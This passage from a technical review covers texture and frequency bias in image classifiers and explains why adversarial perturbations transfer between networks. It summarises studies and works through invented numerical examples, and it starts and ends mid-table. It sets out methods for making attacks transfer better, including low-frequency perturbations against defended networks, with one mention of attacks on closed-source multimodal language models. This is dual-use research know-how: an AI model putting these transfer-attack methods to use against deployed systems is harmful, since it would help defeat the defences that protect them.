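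| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

In ordinary photographs, then, patches 9 pixels wide contain a lot of information about the label, and repainting the photographs removes most of it. This fits the data-side explanation.

### Augmentation, objectives and architecture

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tests whether shape is harder than texture for a convolutional network to learn. One test uses Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the shape and texture cues are both letters and differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

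They then looked for the aspects of ImageNet training that produce the bias. One is random cropping. Standard training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8 percent of a picture, and these often cut through an object's outline but leave its texture intact. Using central crops instead raised the shape score of a ResNet-50 from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Other changes to the training pictures had effects that added up:

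| Training of ResNet-50, each row adding to the one above | Shape score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Random noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to more pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many passes | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated scored 32.3 percent, against 21.9 percent for one trained on labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly, scored 37.0 percent. But training on labels with the same alterations gave 40.4 percent, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's effect.

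Architecture also affected the score. AlexNet scored about 8 points higher than ResNet-50 with ordinary supervised training, and about 15 points higher with two objectives that did not use labels. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, an operation related to the one in vision transformers, lowered the score only slightly, from 23.2 to 20.2 percent. Convolution itself therefore does not seem to cause texture bias.

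A network with a low shape score can still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from the last convolutional layer of an ordinary AlexNet. It identified the shape in cue-conflict pictures 77.9 percent of the time and the texture 65.6 percent of the time.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network might follow texture when the cues conflict and still depend on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They had three objections to the original test:

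- The texture in the pictures also includes colour and pieces of outline.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object with texture, which strengthens the texture signal.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) also objected to the amount of texture in the pictures and to hand-picked textures.

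Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall layout, while a 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also disrupts local shape. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths faint detail but keeps strong edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained:

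| Who classified the pictures | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

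By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 depends much more on local shape than on texture. Newer training, with stronger augmentation and more passes through the data, greatly reduced that dependence without changing the architecture. EfficientNet remained as fragile as the standard ResNet-50 despite modern training, so architecture may still contribute.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable than the comparison between networks, because the two interventions differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, shuffling left about 18 percent of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left about 52 percent of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial seams. When the researchers drew the seams of an 8-by-8 grid on unshuffled photographs, the standard ResNet-50 kept only 54 percent of its accuracy. It kept 7 percent after full shuffling, so the seams explain only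 part of the loss.

The choice of categories also matters, because telling a cat from a truck requires less detail than telling two breeds of dog apart. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62 percent of its accuracy after texture reduction and 24 percent after local shape disruption. Local shape mattered more in 88 percent of the classes, but the network also relied on texture.

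### Replies and a new test

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replied to Burgert and colleagues that a fair comparison must remove equal amounts of useful information. They used blur to reduce texture and warping to bend the objects' shapes, and estimated how much information each removed by measuring how well a fixed set of hand-designed image features still separated the 16 categories. When the two removed equal amounts by this estimate, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, reversing the earlier conclusion.

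However, blur also damages shape. At a typical setting, the correlation between the edges in the blurred and original pictures fell to 0.57, so some of the lost accuracy may come from softened outlines. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the damage estimate to the same 800 clean pictures, using up to 512 dimensions, so some of the separation it measures may be specific to those pictures.

Hoak and colleagues looked for the effects of texture in unaltered photographs. They first recorded which object classes a network predicted for pictures of pure texture, such as stripes or honeycomb. They then assigned each ImageNet photograph the texture that produced the most similar predictions. Accuracy differed by up to 66 percent between photographs with the usual texture for their class and photographs with other textures. But because the assignment used the network's predictions, a photograph misclassified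 for any reason would tend to receive the texture of the wrong class. Human raters, choosing from four options, agreed with the assigned textures in 61 percent of cases, which suggests that the assignments only partly reflect real textures.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the cue-conflict test more closely in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the original cue-conflict pictures, agreement was 0.73 on shape but only 0.29 on texture. If people often cannot tell what the texture is, their high shape scores partly reflect unclear pictures.

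Another problem is that the shape score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could give any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, they named the shape in 4 percent of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21 percent. When they could give only the test's own categories, they named the shape in 20 percent and the texture in 30 percent. Calculated from these averages, the shape score is 16 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second, for the same networks and pictures.

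Kim and colleagues built a new test with 6,000 clearer pictures from 20 categories. It scores each cue by how high the correct label ranks among all 1,000 labels. An ordinary ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. The new figure depends on the choice of categories, since the researchers chose ten that are easy to recognise by shape and ten by texture. It shows that the network can use both cues when they are clear, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes in an ordinary photograph.

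### Coarse textures and sharp outlines

Burgert and colleagues checked that their filter reduced texture partly by measuring the energy left at high frequencies. This treats texture as fine detail, but a pattern can have the same statistics throughout at any scale. Stripes one pixel wide and stripes four pixels wide are both textures:

(1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, …)

(1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, …).

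The narrow stripes have all their energy at the highest frequency. The wide stripes have about 85 percent of theirs at a quarter of that frequency. The other 15 percent is at three quarters of the highest frequency, and it sharpens the boundaries between the stripes, just as high frequencies sharpen an object's outline.

Blurring the stripes, by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours, leaves the narrow ones with a third of their contrast. The wide ones become

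(⅓, 1, 1, ⅓, −⅓, −1, −1, −⅓, …),

which are still plainly stripes, with softer boundaries. The same blur has thus removed most of a fine texture, kept a coarse one and weakened the outlines.

An energy spectrum alone cannot separate texture from shape either. White noise, which is a texture, has equal energy at every frequency on average, and so does a single bright pixel on a dark background, which is not a texture.

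Studies of trained networks confirm that reliance on texture and reliance on high frequencies do not always occur together. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks can rely too heavily on low frequencies even when the image classes differ mainly in texture. Conversely, the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on Stylized-ImageNet relied mainly on shape, yet blurring the images reduced its accuracy more than that of an ordinary ResNet-50. They suggest that the paintings used to make the dataset contained unusually strong high frequencies and that the network depended on sharp edges.

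Texture and high-frequency content do overlap somewhat, however. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the cue-conflict pictures before showing them to a large CLIP vision transformer. Its shape score started at 60 percent and rose steadily as the blur increased, although the network had not changed. In these pictures, the texture cue evidently depends more on fine detail than the shape cue does.

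Blur therefore affects the main measurements in different ways:

| Measurement | Effect of blur | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shape score on cue-conflict pictures | Weakens the texture cue more than the shape cue | The score depends on the sharpness of the pictures as well as on the network |
| Accuracy after ordinary blur | Removes fine texture and fine outline together | The loss may overstate reliance on texture |
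| Accuracy after bilateral filtering | Smooths faint detail but keeps strong edges | The loss may understate reliance on bold textures, such as a zebra's stripes |
| Accuracy after low-pass filtering | Removes a frequency band, whatever it depicts | The loss measures reliance on that band, not on texture |

The last row applies to the filtering experiments of Yin and colleagues and of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. Their networks used fine detail, but that detail could have been fur, the edge of an ear or both.

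### Shape preference after adversarial training

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three ordinary ImageNet networks with adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. They measured shape scores on the cue-conflict pictures. They also tested both versions on altered photographs, using only those whose originals both versions had classified correctly. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training:

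| Network | Shape score | Accuracy on shuffled photographs | Accuracy on silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% → 65% | 35% → 17% | 8% → 9% |
| GoogLeNet | 25% → 66% | 50% → 31% | 10% → 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% → 70% | 58% → 34% | 4% → 22% |

The adversarially trained networks did worse on shuffled images, which disrupt shape, and better on silhouettes, which remove texture, as one would expect if they relied more on shape. Adversarial training also lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76 to 58 percent.

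The adversarially trained networks may get higher shape scores because they respond less to fine detail, rather than because they are more sensitive to shape. Blurring the pictures, which removes fine detail, also raises the scores. Chen and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of the adversarially trained networks looked smoother, and that in AlexNet these filters blocked much of the random noise added to a picture. They also found that many internal units had become detectors of simple patterns, including colours and textures, rather than of objects. A weaker response to fine detail would also fit the earlier findings that adversarial training shifts perturbations and gradients towards lower frequencies.

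Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary one. The original cue-conflict test showed a clear shift towards shape, but their own test showed no significant shift, and adversarial training did not make the networks better at recognising either cue. They had expected no change and counted this result as support for their test. The result is therefore not independent evidence that adversarial training does not change shape preference. The shuffled photographs and silhouettes suggest that some shift is real, because neither depends on style transfer.

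### A narrower claim about local patterns

A shape score alone cannot explain why perturbations transfer. Cue-conflict images replace an object's whole texture, whereas an adversarial perturbation may change each pixel by only a few brightness levels. A network could classify cue-conflict images by texture and still be insensitive to small texture changes. The score also varies with data augmentation, so convolutional networks do not share a fixed texture bias that could make perturbations transfer between them.

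Texture bias can help explain transfer only if it means reliance on small local patterns, rather than a preference for texture over shape. Two networks trained on similar photographs may learn many of the same patterns, from a few pixels to a few dozen pixels wide. Some would be patches of fur or bark and others pieces of outline, and they need not all have high frequencies. A perturbation could then transfer by slightly altering patterns that both networks use.

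The BagNets showed that such patterns are enough to classify many photographs, and the shuffling experiments showed that shuffling images at about this scale easily disrupts ordinary networks. Neither result shows that two networks use the same patterns or respond to the same small changes in them. Showing that requires transfer tests, for instance with source models trained on Stylized-ImageNet, or between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Vision transformers tolerate disrupted local shape better, which suggests that they may share fewer of these patterns with convolutional networks.

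## Which frequencies carry an attack from one model to another

A frequency band contributes to transfer only if, in that band, the perturbation has energy, the target model is sensitive, and the two networks' gradients agree. For small perturbations, a simple formula combines these conditions.

### Splitting transfer into bands

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and d a small perturbation. The target's loss rises by about g · d. Waves of different frequencies have a dot product of zero, so this splits into one term per band:

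g · d = g_low · d_low + g_high · d_high.

Suppose d has length ε and points along the source model's gradient, which is the best single step under a Euclidean limit. For each band, let s be the band's share of the energy in the source's gradient and t its share in the target's. Let c be the cosine similarity of the two gradients within the band, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The target's loss then rises by ε, times the length of its gradient, times the sum over bands of

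√(s t) × c.

This sum is the cosine similarity of the two whole gradients.

In an invented example, the source and target models' gradients each have 20 percent of their energy in low frequencies and 80 percent in high ones. Their cosine similarity is 0.3 in the low band and 0.05 in the high band. The low band contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the overall similarity and the high band contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, for a total of 0.10. A plot of the perturbation's energy would show mostly high frequencies, although most of its effect on the target comes from low ones.

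An experimenter who filters the perturbation must also decide whether to enlarge what is left to the original size. In the table, 1 is the effect of the full perturbation on the source:

| Part of the perturbation kept | Effect on target, as filtered | Effect on target, enlarged | Effect on source, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Low band | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.447 |
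| High band | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.894 |

The enlarged low band affects the target more than the full perturbation does, although it is less than half as effective on the source. This advantage on the target depends on how much better the gradients agree at low frequencies. When source and target have the same spectrum, low-pass filtering helps only if the low-band similarity is more than 1 + 1/√s times the high-band similarity. In this example the threshold is about 3.2 and the actual ratio is 6.

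The formula holds only for small changes. A rise in loss changes the target model's prediction only if it is large enough to overcome the image's margin. Under a max-norm limit, the sign operation also moves energy between frequency bands. The formula is therefore more useful for interpreting experiments than for predicting transfer rates.

Researchers often measure the agreement between two networks by averaging the cosine similarity of their gradients over many pictures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks transferred more often between networks with more similar gradients. It criticises the measure, however, for counting every pixel, including the many to which robust networks hardly respond. The measure also combines all frequencies, so a value of 0.10 could come from agreement in either band or in both. To separate the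 bands, one would transform both gradients into frequencies and compute the similarity within each. This requires many pictures, because unrelated gradients with n entries typically have a similarity of about 1/√n by chance, which is 0.003 for a whole 224-pixel colour picture but 0.018 for a band with 3,072 entries.

The energy shares s and t are easier to measure. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) averages the logarithm of the gradient's magnitude within each ring of the frequency plane and reports the share in the outer, higher-frequency half of the rings. A flat spectrum would score 0.5. ResNet-50 scored 0.55, a vision transformer 0.37, and robust models 0.28 on average. Such differences limit transfer even if the gradients agree equally well in every band. If the source has 80 percent of its energy in high frequencies and the target has 20 percent, the √(s t) terms add up to 0.8, compared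 with 1 if their shares matched.

### Learning from relabelled perturbations

If transfer comes from patterns that both networks learned from the data, the perturbations should contain patterns that predict labels. In 2019 Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They:

1. trained an ordinary network;
2. perturbed each training picture until that network assigned it to a chosen wrong class;
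3. relabelled the picture with that class;
4. trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had a Euclidean norm of at most 0.5, or about two of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The wrong class was random in one version, while in the other it was always the next class in the list, which gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label. The researchers also used Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

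| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the new CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7 percent of the time and the shifted label only 16.2 percent of the time, so it had learned mainly from the perturbations. A network that had learned from the visible content of those pictures would have labeled every cat as the next class and gotten almost every test picture wrong. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8 percent correct labels and 65.5 percent shifted ones. Small perturbations seldom change an adversarially trained network's output, so the ones computed on it add little that predicts the new label.

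Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that contained mainly robust features. For each original picture, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two similarly. A network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures was 85.4 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 48.2 percent accurate under attacks with a Euclidean limit of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original pictures gave 95.3 percent accuracy on clean pictures and 4.5 percent under attack.

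To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on the next-class pictures, which had been perturbed using a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained target network of the same architecture. The same held when they counted only cases in which the target predicted the attacker's chosen class. One would expect this if the ResNet-50 and the target rely on the same predictive patterns.

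However, the experiment covered only five architectures, and their similarity to ResNet-50 could account for the trend. More similar architectures might both learn more easily from ResNet-50's perturbations and be more easily fooled by them. The networks would still share patterns, but partly because of their architecture. The experiment also did not separate frequencies, so the shared patterns could be fine, coarse or both. The result therefore supports the data-side explanation of transfer in general rather than the version based on fine detail.

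### Leaked features and perturbations that do not transfer

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the new networks might have learned from faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by only 0.1. The feature is robust, because that change is too small to turn a cat's value into a dog's. After random relabelling, the feature averages 0 for both labels. If each perturbation moves it by 0.1 towards the new label, the averages become 0.1 and −0.1, and a network can learn from the difference.

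Goh trained a new linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier. With randomly relabelled pictures, it reached 23.5 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10. The CIFAR-10 figure to compare this with is 63.3 percent, not the 88 percent Goh uses, which is the Restricted ImageNet result. Leakage of robust features therefore explains at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance, and nonlinear features might explain more. With the next-class labels, accuracy was 6.8 percent, below chance, because robust features there indicate the wrong class. The next-class experiment is the more reliable of the two and is the one Ilyas and colleagues used to study transfer.

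A second reply tested whether all adversarial perturbations contain predictive patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one ResNet-18 but not others. At each step, the attack pushed the source network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other ResNet-18s on the correct one. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18, counting only answers that matched the chosen class, and repeated the relabelling experiment:

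| Attack | Success on source | Success on new network | Correct labels after training on the perturbations | Shifted labels after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max-norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max-norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations fooled the source almost every time but hardly transferred, and networks trained on them learned only the visible content. In terms of the formula, a perturbation can have a large dot product with the source's gradient and almost none with the target's. A source network's vulnerability in some band is therefore no evidence by itself that another network shares it. (With ordinary PGD under the max-norm, too, the new network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations, so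 the preference that Ilyas and colleagues found depends on the set-up.)

Nakkiran also showed how a classifier can become vulnerable when the data contain no non-robust features. A ResNet-18 was trained to separate nearly white pictures from nearly black ones, with a tenth of the training labels wrong. A simple rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value, but the network memorised the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test picture.

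Ilyas and colleagues replied by adding Nakkiran's perturbations to their plot of learning against transfer. The new point fit the trend, which strengthens the evidence that learning and transfer are linked.

### Networks trained on filtered pictures

In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained networks that see only part of the frequency spectrum and tested whether perturbations transferred between each of them and an ordinary network. They used CIFAR-10, the SVHN house numbers and Small ImageNet, a set of 224-pixel photographs in ten broad classes. Their low-pass networks received only the frequencies inside a central square of the frequency plane, and their high-pass networks received only those outside it. The filter stayed in place during the attack, an iterative method designed for transfer, with a max-norm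 limit of 0.03, or about 8/255.

The pattern was similar on all three datasets:

- Perturbations from the ordinary network fooled high-pass networks about equally well however strict the filter was. High-pass networks classified only about 10 percent of the perturbed pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, 20 percent on SVHN and 50 percent on Small ImageNet.
- Perturbations from high-pass networks fooled the ordinary network less often as the filter became stricter.
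- Transfer between the ordinary network and low-pass networks weakened in both directions as the filter became stricter.

Bernhard and colleagues conclude that perturbations confined to high frequencies are inefficient, and that the features an ordinary network shares with a low-pass one are mostly robust. On CIFAR-10, perturbations computed on the ordinary network were spread fairly evenly across frequencies, while those computed on a low-pass network were mostly low-frequency.

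It is tempting to infer from the one-sided transfer that ordinary and high-pass networks have little in common at high frequencies. But cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the asymmetry. The asymmetry can arise even when two classifiers agree perfectly wherever both can see. Take the invented cat-and-dog classifier from the discussion of measurement, which gets most of a typical cat's score from its low and middle waves, and suppose that a filtered classifier keeps the same weights but sees only some of the waves. The table gives the Euclidean size of the perturbation needed to cancel a typical cat's score:

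| Waves the filtered classifier sees | Ordinary classifier's attack on the filtered one | Filtered classifier's attack on the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Low and middle | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| Low only | 301.5 | 62.0 |
| All 16 high waves | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| 4 of the high waves | 1.3 | 15.5 |

An attack made against the ordinary classifier needs a size of 6.2 to fool it. The table reproduces all three findings. High-pass classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on faint evidence, and removing each wave from their input reduces their evidence and their vulnerability in equal proportion. The ordinary classifier resists attacks made against them because those attacks leave its coarse evidence intact.

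Real networks agree less than those in the invented example, where removing the single low wave would hardly affect the attack on the ordinary classifier. On Small ImageNet, perturbations from a high-pass network transferred poorly even when the filter removed only the central 10 by 10 entries of the frequency plane, about 0.2 percent of the total. Either the ordinary network is especially sensitive to those few low frequencies, as the small low-frequency margins on ImageNet would suggest, or a network trained without them learns different patterns in the rest of the spectrum.

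Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that attacks from high-pass networks transfer weakly partly because those networks learn different patterns from ordinary ones. Maiya and colleagues found that high-frequency attacks fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network when they use its own gradients, so high-pass networks may respond to other patterns in the same frequency band.

Bernhard and colleagues also trained networks to give similar outputs for a picture and its low-pass version. This raised accuracy under PGD to as much as 41 percent on SVHN, where most of the label information is coarse, but gave no robustness on CIFAR-10 or Small ImageNet. Requiring similar outputs for both the low-pass and the high-pass version worked better on those two datasets, with accuracy under attack of up to 12 percent on CIFAR-10 and 36 percent on Small ImageNet. The effect of the same constraint thus varied greatly with the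 dataset, which again suggests that the data is one source of the vulnerability.

### Low-frequency attacks on ordinary and defended networks

By 2018 several researchers had improved attacks by smoothing the perturbation or the gradient. Smoothing removes high frequencies but also leaves the attack fewer values to choose, and either effect could have explained the improvement. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two by restricting an iterated attack to the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen cosine patterns. In their main comparison of source and target models, they kept the lowest 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 patterns in an ImageNet picture, or about 18 percent. This makes "low" a broad category that extends to 64 cycles per picture.

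They used 1,000 pictures, with a max-norm limit of 16/255. The targets were:

- an ordinary network, NASNet;
- an adversarially trained network;
- the same adversarially trained network behind each of four preprocessing steps, taken from the best defences in a 2017 competition. One step removed noise with a trained network, one resized and padded the picture at random, one shifted and rotated it, and one smoothed it.

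The sources were one ordinary network, a group of three ordinary networks, one adversarially trained network and a group of three such networks.

Low-frequency perturbations transferred to the defended targets much better than unrestricted ones, and the other three restrictions did worse. The benefit therefore comes from the low frequencies rather than from having fewer values to choose. The preprocessing steps gave almost no extra protection. When the perturbations came from adversarially trained sources, the defended networks were nearly as vulnerable as the ordinary one.

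Restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not improve transfer between ordinary networks. Sharma and colleagues infer that these networks also share vulnerabilities at higher frequencies, and that adversarial training removes many of the higher-frequency ones but leaves the low-frequency vulnerabilities. These may remain because the perturbations used in training are rarely low-frequency.

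The formula shows that the contrast doesn't require defended and ordinary networks to agree with the source to different degrees. Suppose the source's gradient has 20 percent of its energy in low frequencies and its cosine similarity with every target is the same number c in both bands:

| Target | Target's energy in low frequencies | Effect of full perturbation | Effect of low band, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
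| Ordinary | 20% | 1.00 c | 0.45 c |
| Defended | 80% | 0.80 c | 0.89 c |

Restricting the attack to low frequencies weakens it against the ordinary target and strengthens it against the defended one, because the defended target is more sensitive to low frequencies. The result for ordinary networks also limits how much more they can agree at low frequencies than at others. If their gradients had flat spectra, the low band would hold 18 percent of the energy, and filtering would help if agreement in that band were more than about 3.3 times as high as elsewhere. Filtering did not help, so the ratio is probably lower, although the max-norm limit makes this estimate rough.

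On CIFAR-10 the restriction made transfer worse. The target was an adversarially trained network that made errors on 12.9 percent of clean pictures. The table gives the attack's success with a limit of 8/255, using its own gradients or those of other networks with the same architecture:

| Patterns kept | Own gradients | Adversarially trained source | Ordinary source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
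| 24 × 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The last column is little help in comparing frequencies, because attacks from an ordinary source barely worked with any number of patterns. The column for the adversarially trained source is more useful. If these rates include the clean errors, the 64 coarsest patterns (8 by 8), a sixteenth of the total, account for about half of the attack's extra errors. Low frequencies are therefore responsible for much of the transfer even here, but higher frequencies add to it.

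Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to image size. All the frequencies in a 32-pixel image would fit within the smallest low-frequency band they tested on ImageNet.

The ImageNet result also has a practical limitation, because it compares perturbations of equal max-norm but unequal visibility. At 16/255, low-frequency perturbations are visible, while unrestricted ones are much harder to notice.

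### Do smoother perturbations transfer better?

Results from later attacks are mixed, and most of these attacks change more than the frequency. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023) let the attack choose which cosine patterns to keep for each picture, on the grounds that the most influential frequencies vary from picture to picture. Transfer improved by 11.7 percent, averaged over five attacks, three source networks and six ordinary targets. But the attack kept only about a third of the patterns, mostly for brightness rather than colour, and the researchers raised the max-norm limit proportionally to compensate. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger changes in brightness.

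Wujunde (2019), in *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions*, found a larger difference using whole synthetic images. The experiment started from the idea that gradients passed back through a network's layers pick up high-frequency noise specific to its design, so smoother images should depend less on the source network and transfer better. Wujunde generated images that VGG-19 confidently labelled "starfish" and tested 100 of them on four other networks. Unrestricted images, which looked like fine noise, transferred 1 to 2 percent of the time. Images from four methods that suppressed high frequencies transferred 67 to 96 percent of the time. A fifth method also produced smooth images, but by trial and error instead of by following gradients, and at most 1 percent of them transferred.

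A smooth image transfers only if other networks also recognise its coarse patterns. These images were also generated from scratch rather than by slightly altering photographs, so they could contain large, bold patterns. An ordinary perturbation has to affect the classifier despite the photograph's own content.

Two attacks from 2026 also favour low frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports that its perturbations transfer well between architectures and have much more low-frequency energy than those of competing methods. The attack alters the compressed code from which an image generator rebuilds the picture, so the generator may improve transfer for reasons other than smoothness. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) weakens the high frequencies in the source model's gradient to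 attack models that describe pictures in words. Removing this filter lowered transfer by a few percentage points on two commercial models and raised it slightly on a third. Only the filter changed, so this comparison is better evidence about frequency, but the effect was small and depended on the target.

Conversely, *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (2021) proposes removing low frequencies from fingerprints, which are inputs made to help an owner recognise copies of a network and should not transfer to unrelated networks. On ImageNet, its example filter removes about 0.4 percent of the cosine patterns, all among the coarsest.

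The frequencies that work best against one network may not work best against others. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests this with an attack that queries the target and sees only its predicted labels. Concentrating the initial perturbation on the single cosine frequency to which ResNet-50 was most sensitive improved success on ResNet-50 by 8.5 percent with 50 queries, compared with a broad mixture of frequencies chosen to suit many networks. Specialising the perturbation to another network in the same way reduced success on a vision transformer by 21 percent. These results do not measure transfer alone, because the attack goes on to query its target after the initial perturbation.

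Middle-frequency perturbations may transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, because Chen and colleagues found them damaging to both. The two families would still have to respond to the same patterns at those frequencies.

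## Changing the source model's frequency or texture preference

Besides filtering perturbations, researchers can change the source model so that it relies less on fine detail or texture, then measure how well its perturbations transfer. If perturbations transfer between ordinary classifiers because they all rely on fine detail, a source that relies on it less should produce perturbations that fool them less often. Most experiments have found that such sources produce perturbations that fool them more often, although each experiment also changed something other than the source's preference.

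### Smoother activations

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, changed the frequency preference of two CLIP models, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, by replacing their ReLUs with a smoothed version. This function is the ordinary ReLU when its parameter β is 1, and it gets smoother as β decreases. They then fine-tuned each model on CIFAR-10.

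The preference was measured by gradually replacing one frequency band of a picture with the same band of a picture from a different class. The sensitivity to that band is the total movement in the model's output divided by the size of the change. The low band covers the lowest quarter of the frequency range, and the high band covers the top fifth. In the ResNet-50, lowering β to 0.7 reduced high-frequency sensitivity by about a third and left low-frequency sensitivity almost unchanged.

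They attacked each model with PGD, using a max-norm limit of 0.03 (about 8/255), and tried 5,000 of the resulting pictures on the other model, which kept its ordinary ReLUs:

| Source | β | Low-frequency sensitivity divided by high | Source's accuracy under PGD | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 1.59 | 41.2% | 55.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 40.7% | 54.80% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 28.1% | 54.36% |
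| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 2.39 | 26.6% | 53.54% |
| ResNet-101 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 33.9% | 53.85% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 35.5% | 54.43% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 22.4% | 52.95% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.7% | 52.75% |

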